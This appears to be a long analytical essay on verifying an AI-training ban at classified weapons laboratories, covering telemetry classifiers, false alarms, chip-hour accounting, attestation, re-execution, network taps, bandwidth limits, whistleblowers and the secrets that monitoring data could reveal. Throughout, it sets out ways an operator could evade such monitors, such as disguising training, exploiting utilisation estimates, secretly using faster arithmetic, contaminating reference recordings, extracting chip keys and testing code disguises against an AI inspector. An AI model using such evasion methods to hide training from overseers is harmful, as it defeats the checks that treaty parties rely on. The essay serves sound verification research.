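But Scher and Thiergart had in mind a state that might spend billions of dollars evading an agreement. They want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long. Slowing training by 28–69% makes it take only 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would need 39 to 91 hours instead of 28, and a delay of less than three days would deter few governments from training a secret model.

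A state can therefore afford to disguise its training, but the disguise also has to work. A state would look for the best disguise available, so a monitor should pay more attention to the 43% than to the average of 92.2%. In the last round, disguises tailored to the previous version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier escaped it up to 94% of the time. The attacks also used only standard AI software, so they do not show what someone who can rewrite the chip's low-level programs might achieve. The evidence that defenders have the advantage is strong for customers who rent chips from a cloud company, but much weaker for governments.

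The energy argument is also weaker at a weapons laboratory. It compares training with inference, but a simulation can also run a chip at full power for days, so training would not stand out by using more energy. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises that imitate non-AI programs, and their classifier caught about 99% of them, but the imitated programs were simple.

### 880,000 alarms a day

A false alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low until a monitor applies it to a whole machine. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. For 10,000 chips doing only permitted work:

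10,000 chips × 2,880 windows × 0.0306 ≈ 880,000 false alarms a day

Rahman and Tajdari started a new window every 15 seconds, which would double the number. They point out that a monitor can make the classifier less sensitive but would then miss more training. Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about one in 29 million windows. Their main test had 26,496 windows, far too few to show that any classifier is that reliable.

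A large training run uses many chips for a long time, so a monitor should combine results across chips rather than investigate each window separately. Suppose 1,000 chips work on one permitted job, and the classifier makes its mistakes at random. It would flag about 31 of them as training at any moment, and almost never more than 60. If the job were training, it would flag about 989. A monitor that raised an alarm only when more than half the chips were flagged would catch the training run with virtually no false alarms.

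Pooling over time works in a similar way. In their simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues compared each five-minute observation with a large collection of permitted work. They calculated *p*, roughly the share of permitted observations that look at least as much like training, and gave the new observation a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

The monitor multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary observation with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, and a suspicious one with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. During permitted work, the product occasionally rises but then falls again. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the method raised three false alarms.

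Both kinds of pooling assume that errors are more or less independent. Pooling solves the problem if the 3.06% error rate means that the classifier misclassifies every program about 3% of the time, but not if it means that the same 3% of programs are always misclassified. If 1,000 chips run the same simulation and that simulation looks like training, the classifier flags all 1,000, and a majority vote only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer. Pooling over time fails in the same way. A program that scores a *p* of 0.03 in every observation multiplies the total by 2.9 each time, so the total would pass 1,000 after seven observations, or 35 minutes, every time the laboratory ran the program.

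The evidence so far suggests that errors cluster by program. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to new recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training labelled every window of honest prompt-reading as training. The version trained without those examples flagged 2.4% of the same windows, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both had been trained on data from the same type of chip and probe, and prompt-reading was the only kind of inference in that data.

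If 50 programs do most of a laboratory's work, a 3% error rate of this kind would mean that one or two of them always look like training. The monitor would keep getting alarms about the same programs rather than occasional alarms about random ones, and the laboratory would have to explain those specific programs to resolve them. It might do that once, and the monitor could then add recordings of the programs to its examples of permitted work. However, the classifier would then also be more likely to accept training that resembled them.

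### Checking against declared work

Kimpson's own method looks for departures from a chip's declared work, so it doesn't need to recognise training. The monitor records the current while the chip does its declared work, and software learns what those recordings look like. The software then scores each new five-second window by how unusual it is. The alarm threshold is set so that only 5% of a separate set of declared recordings exceed it, and the alarm goes off when three out of five consecutive windows do.

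On one H200 running a small language model, this check detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day.

A weapons laboratory would need a reference recording for every code, and probably separate ones for very different inputs to the same code. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* flags anything undeclared, and it flagged harmless non-AI programs missing from the reference 99.8% of the time. The recordings also have to cover several days. When Kimpson used a short reference from a single run, the detector flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same correctly declared work on other days. Errors of this kind could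 affect a whole machine at once, so pooling results across chips would not remove them.

The monitor also needs to know that the operator was not training anything while the reference was recorded. Kimpson found that a contaminated reference can keep the check from detecting training, without any visible sign of a problem. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the system with known training runs. At a weapons laboratory, inspectors could not check the recordings by reading the code, because the code is secret.

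## Designs for attestation, network monitoring and accounting for chip time

A monitor could have the operator declare all the work its chips do and then check the declarations, instead of looking for signs of training. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, external sensors combined with re-runs of declared work, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed the layers for AI projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. At a weapons laboratory, the monitor would have to rule out training runs that may take little more than a day, on machines that also run many programs the laboratory can't show to outsiders.

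### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting resembles a financial audit. The monitor counts the chip-hours the facility used (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and compares them with the chip-hours the declared work needed. If the totals nearly match, no time is left for a large undeclared run. In the simplest version, Baker and colleagues calculate the second total like this:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

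Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the declared work achieves. The monitor also has to verify the declared operations, for instance by re-running samples of the work.

Suppose 10,000 H100s run all year, which makes 87.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP of AI inference, and the monitor verifies it. An H100's peak is about 7.2 × 10^18 8-bit operations per hour. At 50% utilisation:

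2.2 × 10^26 ÷ (7.2 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 61 million chip-hours

This accounts for 70% of the year. A classified program used the other 30%, or about 26 million chip-hours. The operator says it was a simulation, but the monitor has no verified operation count to put into the formula, so it cannot account for any of that time. The unexplained chip-hours are enough for about 95 training runs at the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Better meters would only confirm that the chips were busy, which nobody disputes.

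A share of 30% is probably too low for a weapons laboratory. Now that El Capitan is in a classified environment, nearly all of its hours could be unexplained.

Even the verified 70% depends on the utilisation figure. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. If the operator in the example actually reaches 55%, the inference takes 5.6 million fewer chip-hours than the monitor calculates, enough for 22 banned runs. To be safe, the monitor could assume 60%, but then an honest operator who reaches 50% could account for only 58% of the year. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, but a weapons laboratory is unlikely to want a rival's engineers working on its machine.

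The formula is even less suitable for simulation. Memory speed limits many simulations, so their utilisation is low and a small error in estimating it matters more. If the monitor assumed 5% utilisation for the classified program and it achieved 6%, a sixth of its declared time would be free. That is 5% of the facility's year, enough for about 16 banned runs.

An operator might also run both kinds of work on one chip at once. A simple stencil keeps an H100's memory busy but leaves its matrix units idle. Large matrix multiplications need so little data per operation that 5% of the memory bandwidth could in theory support about 230 trillion FLOP per second. On 3,000 chips, that rate would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days without adding any chip-hours. Real training would be slower because some of its steps need more memory traffic. The extra work would raise the chips' power draw, so the monitor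 would need power readings as well as chip-hour counts to detect it.

Baker and colleagues propose two other ways to account for chip time. One estimates total operations from power draw and similar measurements. The other checks whether each chip-hour has the physical signature expected from the declared work. They warn that an operator might compress the work into fewer hours while preserving its signature.

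Measurements can also fit more than one explanation. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the readings from one server fit either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 FLOP of workload B, while those from another fit either 200 FLOP of A or 100 FLOP of B. An operator who did 200 FLOP on each server could declare 100 FLOP on each and hide half of the work. The monitor can counter this by rejecting declarations that imply the servers were used inefficiently. But that requires a list of possible explanations, which the monitor can't make when one of the workloads is secret.

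Counting chip-hours is feasible now, since cloud companies already bill by them, but it is not yet feasible to use the count to assure others that a compute limit has been respected, especially one as low as 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues consider measurements from outside the chip most suitable where a small share of undeclared use is not a major concern.

### Reducing the unexplained share

The simplest option that Baker and colleagues list for non-AI work is to move it to chips that are poor at AI. This is possible today for programs that run acceptably on conventional processors, but the newest supercomputers for weapons work get most of their speed from accelerators. El Capitan's chips combine both types of processor in one package, so its laboratory would need a separate machine. But a machine built from conventional processors could also complete a banned training run within days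 if it were as large as China's LineShine.

The laboratory could instead do the task with a neural network and have the monitor verify it as AI work. But the network would have to learn from the results of the secret weapons simulation, so the laboratory would still need to run that simulation. It would also have to declare the training, which could give inspectors access to the results.

Open inspection lets the monitor rule out machines that run unclassified programs, such as Tuolumne, but it doesn't help with classified programs.

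The two remaining options are to classify the secret program as non-AI from its code or data movements, and to develop a way to verify it without disclosing it. In either case, both sides must trust the hardware that handles the secrets.

### Attestation

With attestation, the chip itself reports which software it is running. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the digital signatures on the firmware and operating system. It refuses to load software without an approved signature.
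2. **Measurement.** The approved system software calculates a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one.
3. **Signed report.** The chip signs the hash with a secret key that should never leave the chip. It includes a random number that the monitor has just supplied, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
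4. **Comparison.** The monitor checks the signature and looks up the hash in a list of approved programs.

The chip's manufacturer normally decides which system software to approve. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor who distrusts the manufacturer might take over this authority.

An attestation report shows that a program ran, but it doesn't rule out that others ran too. An operator could discard the report of a training run or connect chips that don't produce reports. Baker and colleagues propose that chips check one another's credentials and keep a count of their reports in storage that the operator can't edit. The monitor could also add up the chip-hours in the reports.

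Another safeguard is licensing, in which chips slow down unless someone regularly confirms receipt of their reports. A weapons laboratory is very unlikely to give a rival the power to slow its computers. In a milder version, some of the operator's own chips grant the licences, and the monitor can watch all communication with those chips but can't block it.

### What a hash leaves out

A hash identifies a program without describing it. The hashes of a weapons code and a training program both look like random digits, so the monitor learns something from a hash only if it already knows which program has that hash.

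Many programs also take their instructions from other files. The Python interpreter, for example, has the same hash whether it runs a training script or a physics script. The chip would therefore have to measure scripts, libraries and input files too. Each time a programmer corrected an error, the hash would change and someone would have to approve the new version.

This approval requires someone to review the code. If inspectors do it, they learn how the laboratory models a weapon. If only the laboratory's staff do it, the monitor has to take their word. Reviewers from a third country would need the trust of both sides and would go home knowing the secrets.

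Baker and colleagues suggest having software do the review and report only a result. It could run under Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties supply encrypted data to an agreed program without seeing one another's data. For declared AI training, they describe a test of the code's structure. The code should have separate parts that measure the error, calculate the gradient and change the weights, and the last part should have this form:

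new weights = old weights + update(all gradients so far)

For a weapons code, the software would have to show that no part of the program works like this, which is harder than confirming a declared structure. An operator could hide the update in a large program. Legitimate programs can also have this structure, such as one that fits a material model to experimental data and may repeatedly adjust the model's parameters using gradients.

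The number of adjustable parameters would be a better guide, since a material model might have dozens and a language model has billions. But this number can depend on the input files, so the software would have to check those too.

An AI model could also inspect the code. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that mutually trusted AI inspectors would require favourable progress in AI. Models have since become much better at reading and writing code, but an operator with a copy of the inspecting model could privately test different ways of disguising code until one passed.

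### Can the chip keep its key secret?

An operator that extracts a chip's key can sign any report it likes. Baker and colleagues give several reasons to expect a determined state to extract keys. Outsiders have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and in 2020 a graduate student defeated an Intel security chip with a laptop. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for secure start-up and Confidential Computing. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region used only for security, which would be easier to protect.

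Manufacturers can't usually repair such flaws after making the chip. On the figures Baker and colleagues use, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A treaty could start with the classified sites, where the cost would be more manageable. Replacing 10,000 H100s, for example, would cost $300 million, about half the price of El Capitan. Agreeing on the replacement chips would be harder. A hidden flaw in them could let the operator forge reports or let the other side steal weapons data, so both sides would want to examine the design and the factory.

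The basic components already exist. NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to evaluate AI models confidentially. A limited open-source system for signing reports about AI work also exists. None of these systems has had to withstand a government that controls the building where the chips are housed, and a system for recording everything a chip runs exists only as a design.

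### Re-running samples on a shared cluster

The monitor could also check a declared program by rerunning parts of it. Baker and colleagues explain how this could work for a physics simulation. The laboratory saves the state of the simulation at regular intervals, and the monitor picks two consecutive saved states at random. A trusted computer loads the earlier state, runs the program and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one.

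The trusted computer would be a small cluster that both sides protect. The monitor supplies and secures the chips so the laboratory can't falsify the result. The laboratory controls everything that leaves the room, searches the operators for storage devices and may block radio signals with a metal enclosure. The monitor receives only a pass or fail, as with the devices that inspectors have tested for verifying nuclear warheads.

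Sampling keeps the cost low. In the earlier example, one banned run would take about 1% of the 26 million classified chip-hours. If the operator invented saved states to cover that time, the chance of selecting at least one false segment among *n* samples would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^*n*

About 300 samples give a 95% chance. If each segment represents 1,000 chip-hours, a trusted cluster of about 35 similar chips could repeat the sampled segments in a year.

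Such a small cluster could not hold a large simulation, though. The Ares demonstration on El Capitan, for example, used 2,048 nodes with four chips each. For grid-based codes, the monitor might re-run only one chip's region and replay the recorded values from neighbouring regions. These values take up about 13 MB per time step for one variable on a region of 512 × 512 × 512 cells, so the laboratory could record them for some of the chips. A global solve would complicate this because every region depends on all the others.

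A matching result also doesn't show how long the original computation took. The operator could declare a slow program, run a faster one that gives the same results, and use the saved time for training. On a GB300, emulated double-precision arithmetic multiplied large matrices about 67 times as fast as the native 64-bit circuits. An operator who declared native arithmetic but secretly used emulation could finish such a calculation in about 1.5% of the declared time.

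The results would differ slightly, but the monitor has to tolerate some differences because parallel programs can add numbers in a different order on each run. In a chaotic simulation, such as one of turbulence, tiny differences grow quickly, so the segments would have to be short. To catch the faster program, the monitor would need to establish how fast the laboratory could have run the calculation, as well as whether the answer was right.

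The largest obstacle is that the laboratory would have to run its secret code on chips that a rival supplied, managed by operators the rival chose. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" even for commercial AI. The available experiments have tested re-execution only on AI training, and only to a limited extent. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters among the work still to be done.

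### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing anything about the secret data. The laboratory would give the monitor hashes of the program, the starting state and the final state, along with a proof that the program turns the starting state into the final one. The monitor could check the proof on an ordinary computer. Scher and Thiergart also use "zero-knowledge" for secure hardware that leaks no sensitive information, but the monitor would still have to trust that hardware.

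Producing these proofs takes far more computing than running the original program. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. A GPU can normally complete such a pass in a fraction of a second. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the program, proving all 26 million classified chip-hours in the example would occupy the entire facility for 300 years.

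Sampling could make such proofs practical. Proving 300 random one-chip-hour segments would take 300,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the facility's annual total. The laboratory would have to save its data after every chip-hour of work and convert its codes into a form that a proof system can handle. Most proof systems use whole numbers, so they need extra computation to reproduce the rounding of double-precision arithmetic.

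Even a proof that took little computation would show only that a particular hidden program produced a particular result. The laboratory could also prove that the program had passed an agreed test for training code, but the test would have the same weaknesses as a software reviewer. Neither proof would show that the chips did nothing else, so the monitor would still need to account for their time.

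### Network taps

A network tap copies data as it passes between computers. In the design by Baker and colleagues, taps record random samples of everything that enters and leaves the accelerators, including the small programs that run on them. A trusted cluster re-runs some of these programs to confirm that they do what the operator claims. Analysts or software then check whether the samples could have come from the declared code alone. Baker and colleagues describe this last step as unsolved.

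For classified work, these samples would contain fragments of weapons codes and their results. A simpler tap could count the bytes and record where they go without copying the contents, and it would also work on encrypted traffic. These records may be enough to tell training from most grid-based simulations, though not from every workload that uses Fourier transforms.

Baker and colleagues expect it to be very difficult to add taps to the links between individual chips, which can carry terabytes per second, often through proprietary hardware inside the package. Links between servers carry around 100 GB per second and are easier to modify, but a tap on them misses what happens inside each server.

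This gap is fairly harmless on El Capitan, where each node has only four accelerators. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about 8 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Newer machines connect many more chips before any data reaches an accessible cable. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, like those in the first part of Mission, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days at half its peak speed, and a tap outside the rack would capture none of the traffic between those chips.

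Scher and Thiergart discuss a more ambitious device called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). A secure processor next to each AI chip could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it can exchange data with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The drawback for a weapons laboratory is that a foreign-approved device would have access to the chip's memory and might be able to disable the chip.

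### Would slower links also block simulation?

A monitor could limit communication between chips instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of 128 chips with slow links between the groups. They consider this one of the most promising approaches because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code.

But 128 chips are enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP on their own. At the 10^15 FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 128 H100s would reach it in 90 days. 128 Rubin GPUs running at half their peak would take about ten days. A group of 16 H100s would need two years, and a group of Rubins could contain no more than one or two chips to take that long.

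Where the limit does prevent groups from training together, its effect on simulation depends mainly on how often the simulation exchanges data. The table compares four programs that run across many groups of 128 H100s. Both simulations give each chip a region of 512 × 512 × 512 cells and exchange one double-precision number for each cell along the region's edges.

| Program | Data each group sends out | Time between exchanges | Bandwidth needed per group |
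|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 8 billion weights | 32 GB or more | 1 second | 32 GB per second |
| The simplest heat-flow stencil | 0.34 GB | 0.64 milliseconds | 520 GB per second |
| Simulation with more work per cell | 0.34 GB | 0.1 seconds | 3.4 GB per second |
| Training that exchanges every 100 steps | 32 GB or more | 100 seconds | 0.3 GB per second |

A limit of 3.2 GB per second would make the ordinary training run at least ten times slower. It would barely affect the simulation with a time step of 0.1 seconds, but it would make the simple stencil about 160 times slower. Many simulations exchange several variables per cell, so they would need correspondingly more bandwidth. A simulation that fits inside one group would not slow down.

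The same limit would barely slow training that exchanges data only every 100 steps. Slowing that training tenfold would require a limit of about 0.03 GB per second, at which each exchange in either simulation would take around ten seconds. A bandwidth limit low enough to block such training would therefore also severely slow most simulations that span several groups.

The two sides would also have to agree on the limit. To show that a proposed limit was too low, the laboratory would have to tell the monitor how much data its codes exchange and how often, which is part of what a network tap would have recorded.

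### Chips that are slow at chosen tasks

Chip designers could instead make training slow on each chip. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) describes recent export controls that limit a chip's total processing performance, its performance density and the speed of its connections. None of these limits targets training specifically, so they can also affect simulation.

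In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose a more selective design that would slow down a dangerous AI model by restricting parts of the chip's memory system, without switching off the whole chip. They tested it on a software model of an NVIDIA A100, using the matrix multiplications that language models perform when reading a prompt and when generating text.

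One restriction shrinks the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's arithmetic units share. Cutting it to an eighth of its size made prompt-reading 80% slower but had almost no effect on text generation. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed text generation instead. Prompt-reading relies on large matrix multiplications that repeatedly use the same data from the cache, whereas text generation mostly waits for data to arrive.

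Training also consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. A stencil computation accesses its data more like text generation does and might keep more of its speed, but it would still need some cache. Three layers of a 512 × 512 × 512 grid take up 6.3 MB in double precision, which would not fit in an eighth of the A100's cache (5 MB). The programmer could solve this by dividing the grid into smaller pieces, but simulations that multiply large matrices would have no such easy fix.

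Ma and Forzani did not test training or physics codes, so the difference between them remains a guess. An 80% loss of speed would also be too small for a treaty. A run would take five times as long, but 10,000 H100s would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days instead of 28 hours.

The circuits would be small, with fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, but they would have to be built into a new chip. Ma and Forzani assume that an adversary can't alter the chip and that someone else decides when to activate the restriction. At a weapons laboratory, both sides would have to agree on who makes that decision. Giving the monitor control would let a rival slow down weapons work, but the laboratory could turn the restriction off if it had control.

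### Staff who are sworn to secrecy

People who work at the laboratory might know about a forbidden run even if the instruments miss it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the layers closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. Scher and colleagues include both in their treaty.

It is hard to let employees speak without their employer finding out what they said. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the monitor secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation wouldn't expose a whistleblower. On a supervised computer, employees could read the operator's declarations about their work and say whether they were accurate. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, but neither could see the screen.

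This arrangement would have to change for weapons laboratories. In the United States, disclosing nuclear weapons data without permission is a crime, and an employee may not know whether an answer would break the law. A treaty could define one question, such as "Do you know of any AI training here above the declared size?", and national law could protect a yes or no answer. The monitor would need another way to investigate a yes answer, since the employee could not describe the project.

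A "no" from staff at such laboratories would be weak evidence, because they often know only about their own projects. Someone who prepares data or maintains the cooling may not know what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could limit the work to a small, carefully vetted group.

The group may also be much smaller than an AI company's. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, but those projects were far larger than a 10^24 FLOP training run. A few people might be enough for a smaller model, especially if AI does some of the engineering.

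Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. Baker and colleagues mention money and asylum, either of which might work for an engineer at a chatbot company. But a government would probably see an offer of asylum to its weapons scientists as an attempt to recruit spies.

Staff could still make cheating riskier. Defeating several of the technical methods would require people to extract a chip's key, bypass a power meter or write false simulation results, and each additional person involved might disclose the cheating.

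Intelligence agencies don't need the laboratory's permission to look for such people, and they already watch rival weapons programmes. But an agency that tells its own government a run took place may be unable to show its evidence to the treaty's other members without exposing its source.

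## What monitoring data could reveal about a classified computation

A weapons laboratory might object to power meters and chip counters even though they don't copy any code. Their readings show when the machine is busy, how many chips each job uses and how the work alternates between arithmetic and memory access. Under a treaty, a rival state could collect these readings for years and compare them with what else it knows about the weapons programme.

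### What a weapons programme may need to hide

The US Department of Energy's public *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) gives some idea of what is secret about a weapons simulation. The group wanted to classify a new code if it contains weapon design information or secret material properties, if its developers adjusted it to match nuclear tests or other classified experiments, or if it uses special methods developed for weapons. The group saw less need to protect the mathematics in general, because many research centres could by then write comparable simulations. But it still wanted to protect certain combinations of methods, so a laboratory's choice of algorithms can be secret even if each algorithm is in a textbook.

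The table lists five things a laboratory might want to hide. The last column is a guess at what a rival would infer from the readings.

| Possible secret | Readings that might expose it | What a rival might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the code | Pattern of power draw or network traffic | What kind of problem the laboratory is working on |
| Algorithm | Length and order of the computing phases | Which methods the laboratory trusts |
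| Problem size | Memory in use, number of chips, running time | How finely the laboratory can model a weapon |
| Timing of campaigns | Changes in load over days and weeks | When the laboratory is preparing an experiment or dealing with an urgent problem |
| Total use | Energy or chip-hours per year | The programme's capacity and priorities |

The Department of Energy set a precedent for keeping load secret when it classified the power levels of its military production reactors, which outsiders could have used to estimate how much weapons material the reactors made. By 1997 the United States had such a large surplus of plutonium and enriched uranium that a review group no longer saw a reason to hide the production totals. A laboratory might likewise see little reason to hide its total computing, since Livermore already publishes El Capitan's power draw at full load.

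The timing of simulation campaigns is probably more sensitive. The group wanted current assessments of warhead reliability kept secret so that no adversary could exploit a weakness. A sudden month of heavy simulation might suggest that the laboratory had found a weakness.

More detailed data can also reveal more. Sailors who sleep near a warhead receive some radiation from it. The rules let the department state one maximum dose at a given distance, but not the dose at each angle, because a reader might deduce which way the warhead points. Similarly, a laboratory might accept a yearly upper limit on its chip-hours but refuse to release a record of every chip for every second.

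Intelligence agencies classify their work under separate rules, but its timing could be just as revealing. If a state switches on a new radar and sees a rival's signal-processing load jump a minute later, it can guess that the rival is intercepting the radar's signals.

Individually harmless readings can also become classified in combination. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes two ways this happens. In classification by association, two unclassified facts form a classified statement when combined. In classification by compilation, a large collection of unclassified items becomes classified because its selection, arrangement or completeness adds value. To check declared work, a monitor would need power recordings labelled with a program's name; each labelled recording is an association, and ten years of recordings are a compilation.

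Los Alamos staff could not release such telemetry on their own authority. Sinkula counts any digital data as a document, and the laboratory's document classifiers are not allowed to rule on information that no official guide covers. The Department of Energy would probably have to write rules for telemetry first.

### What researchers have recovered from physical traces

Most research on physical leakage from accelerators concerns neural networks. In 2022 Maia, Xiao and colleagues inferred the structure of networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). A monitor's current probe would sit in the same place.

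Four years later, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues did this from up to six metres away and through walls. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, and the settings of each layer with 94.0%, without knowing anything about the network beforehand. The method works because a GPU's radio emissions vary with its memory traffic, which depends on the network's structure. They tested five consumer graphics cards, and the range could be much shorter in a hall full of accelerators. Even so, a laboratory would have to consider whether a visiting inspector might be carrying a receiver in a bag.

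Neither of these experiments recovered a network's weights. In *Kraken* (2026), Horváth and colleagues extracted weights from a GPU's tensor cores at close range and still detected leakage from a metre away through glass.

Text can leak too. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied a mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. Each layer has 32 specialised parts, or experts, and the model picks four of them for each token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so the choices for one token could carry at most:

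24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

The model tends to make related choices in different layers, so Nuriyev and Kulp estimated that the choices carry at most 206 bits of information per token. But it takes only about 18 bits to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088. A program that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1% of them from the choices alone. One that looked at 32 tokens together recovered 91.2%, because the surrounding words helped it guess.

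In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts for each token could reveal the text being processed, which matters to a laboratory that uses a chatbot on secret documents, as Los Alamos does on Venado. If the experts sit on different chips, a record of which chips are active might be enough to reveal the choices. However, Nuriyev and Kulp started with a perfect list of the choices and did not try to obtain it from power readings. Counters that report once a second are far too slow for this, because a model processes many tokens in that time, but a current probe might be fast enough.

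For scientific codes, the closest equivalent is the rack experiment by Copos and Peisert. Using a single power sensor, they recognised three of their benchmarks every time when each ran alone: AMG, which solves large sets of equations, GTC, which simulates plasma, and MiniFE, which divides an object into small elements. They still identified MiniFE with about 93% precision and recall after adding the power draw of ten other programs to the recording. Programs with a flat power draw were much harder to recognise. For example, the classifier found only 3% of the recordings of CG, an equation solver, and often mistook it for another program.

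That experiment shows that power readings, like message logs, can reveal which code is running. It provides no evidence about whether they also reveal problem size, because Copos and Peisert used the same input every time. Jain and colleagues' results hint that monitoring data can reveal size, since the particle-physics code MILC changed groups when they gave it a larger grid. None of these researchers recovered, or tried to recover, the physical object being simulated, such as the shape or material of a part.

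A rival state would also need recordings of known programs to learn from. Researchers can record thousands of known neural networks, but a rival state has no copy of an American weapons code to record. It could record its own weapons codes, which solve similar equations, and unclassified American codes on similar chips. A monitoring scheme that labels recordings with the names of declared programs would give it the examples it lacks.

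### Is telemetry "content-agnostic"?

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari call their nine chip counters "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because they measure physical effects such as power and temperature, without access to a model's weights, its training data or the program's logic. This accurately describes what the counters read, and a cloud customer would much prefer these counters to an inspector who reads code.

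An analyst can work out more about a computation than the monitoring data directly records. From a minute of similar readings, Tang and colleagues could usually tell which network design a chip was training, and a customer might well consider that design confidential.

For a simulation, the most revealing counter may be the one for memory in use. Suppose 1,000 chips work on one job and each has 40 GB in use. Together they hold 40 trillion bytes, or 5 trillion double-precision numbers. If the program stores about 50 numbers for each cell:

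5 trillion ÷ 50 = 100 billion cells

In a cube one metre across, each cell would be about 0.2 millimetres wide. The estimate could be far off, because some programs reserve memory they never use and others make cells smaller where more detail is needed. But a rival could make it from one counter and a guess about the program, without seeing any values in the chips' memory.

The other counters show when the job started, how long it ran and how often the laboratory repeated it. This is routine billing information for a company, but at a weapons laboratory it covers three of the five rows in the table above: problem size, the timing of campaigns and total use.

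### Billions of readings or one bit

The obvious answer is to release less. Nine readings a second from 10,000 chips add up quickly:

9 × 10,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.8 billion readings a day

Many of these readings repeat one another, since an idle chip reports nearly the same numbers all day. The useful information is therefore much smaller than the raw total, but still enormous compared with a single daily answer to the question "Did this facility do any forbidden training?" A yes or no is at most one bit, and usually much less. If *p* is the chance of a yes, the average information in the answer is:

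information in bits = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

A daily yes-or-no answer carries one bit on average only if yes and no are equally likely. If the monitor expects a yes on one day in a thousand, the answer carries about 0.011 bits a day on average, or roughly 4 bits over a year.

That protection disappears if the monitor can choose the question. It could ask whether the largest job used more than 5,000 chips, then more than 7,500 or 2,500 depending on the answer, and halve the range each time. Fourteen answers would give the exact number of chips out of 10,000. Six well-chosen answers could identify one program from a list of 50. If the device keeps its recordings, the monitor could ask all of these questions about the same job in one afternoon.

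Even a fixed yes-or-no test for training can leak information when the device runs it every day. Detection errors seem to cluster by program, so a certain weapons code might look like training each time it runs. The daily result would then be yes whenever the laboratory used that code, and a year of results would show the dates of its campaigns. The monitoring party would not know the code's name, but it could compare those dates with flight tests, budget decisions or a visit by a senior official.

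A device with a hidden function could also use its answers to leak other information. At one bit a day, it would need more than eight months to leak a 256-bit encryption key. It would make a false accusation on about half of those days, so the laboratory would soon notice.

More detailed answers make this kind of smuggling much easier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier calculates a probability of training for each chip. If a device reported that number for 10,000 chips every 30 seconds, it would release 28.8 million numbers a day, and nobody would notice small changes in the last digit.

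Giving a single answer for the whole site is safest for the laboratory, but it leaves the monitor with little to investigate. Naming one suspicious chip out of 10,000 reveals only about 13 more bits. The laboratory discloses more when the monitor then asks what the chip was doing. American staff may not even be allowed to say whether the monitor's theory is right, because the "no comment" policy that Sinkula describes forbids them to confirm or deny classified information to people without clearance, even if it has already appeared in public.

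### Collecting less in the first place

A laboratory would be safer still if the sensors never recorded the sensitive details. Slower sampling leaves some of them out, as the table shows. The two accuracy figures come from different experiments, so they do not show that the slower readings are better.

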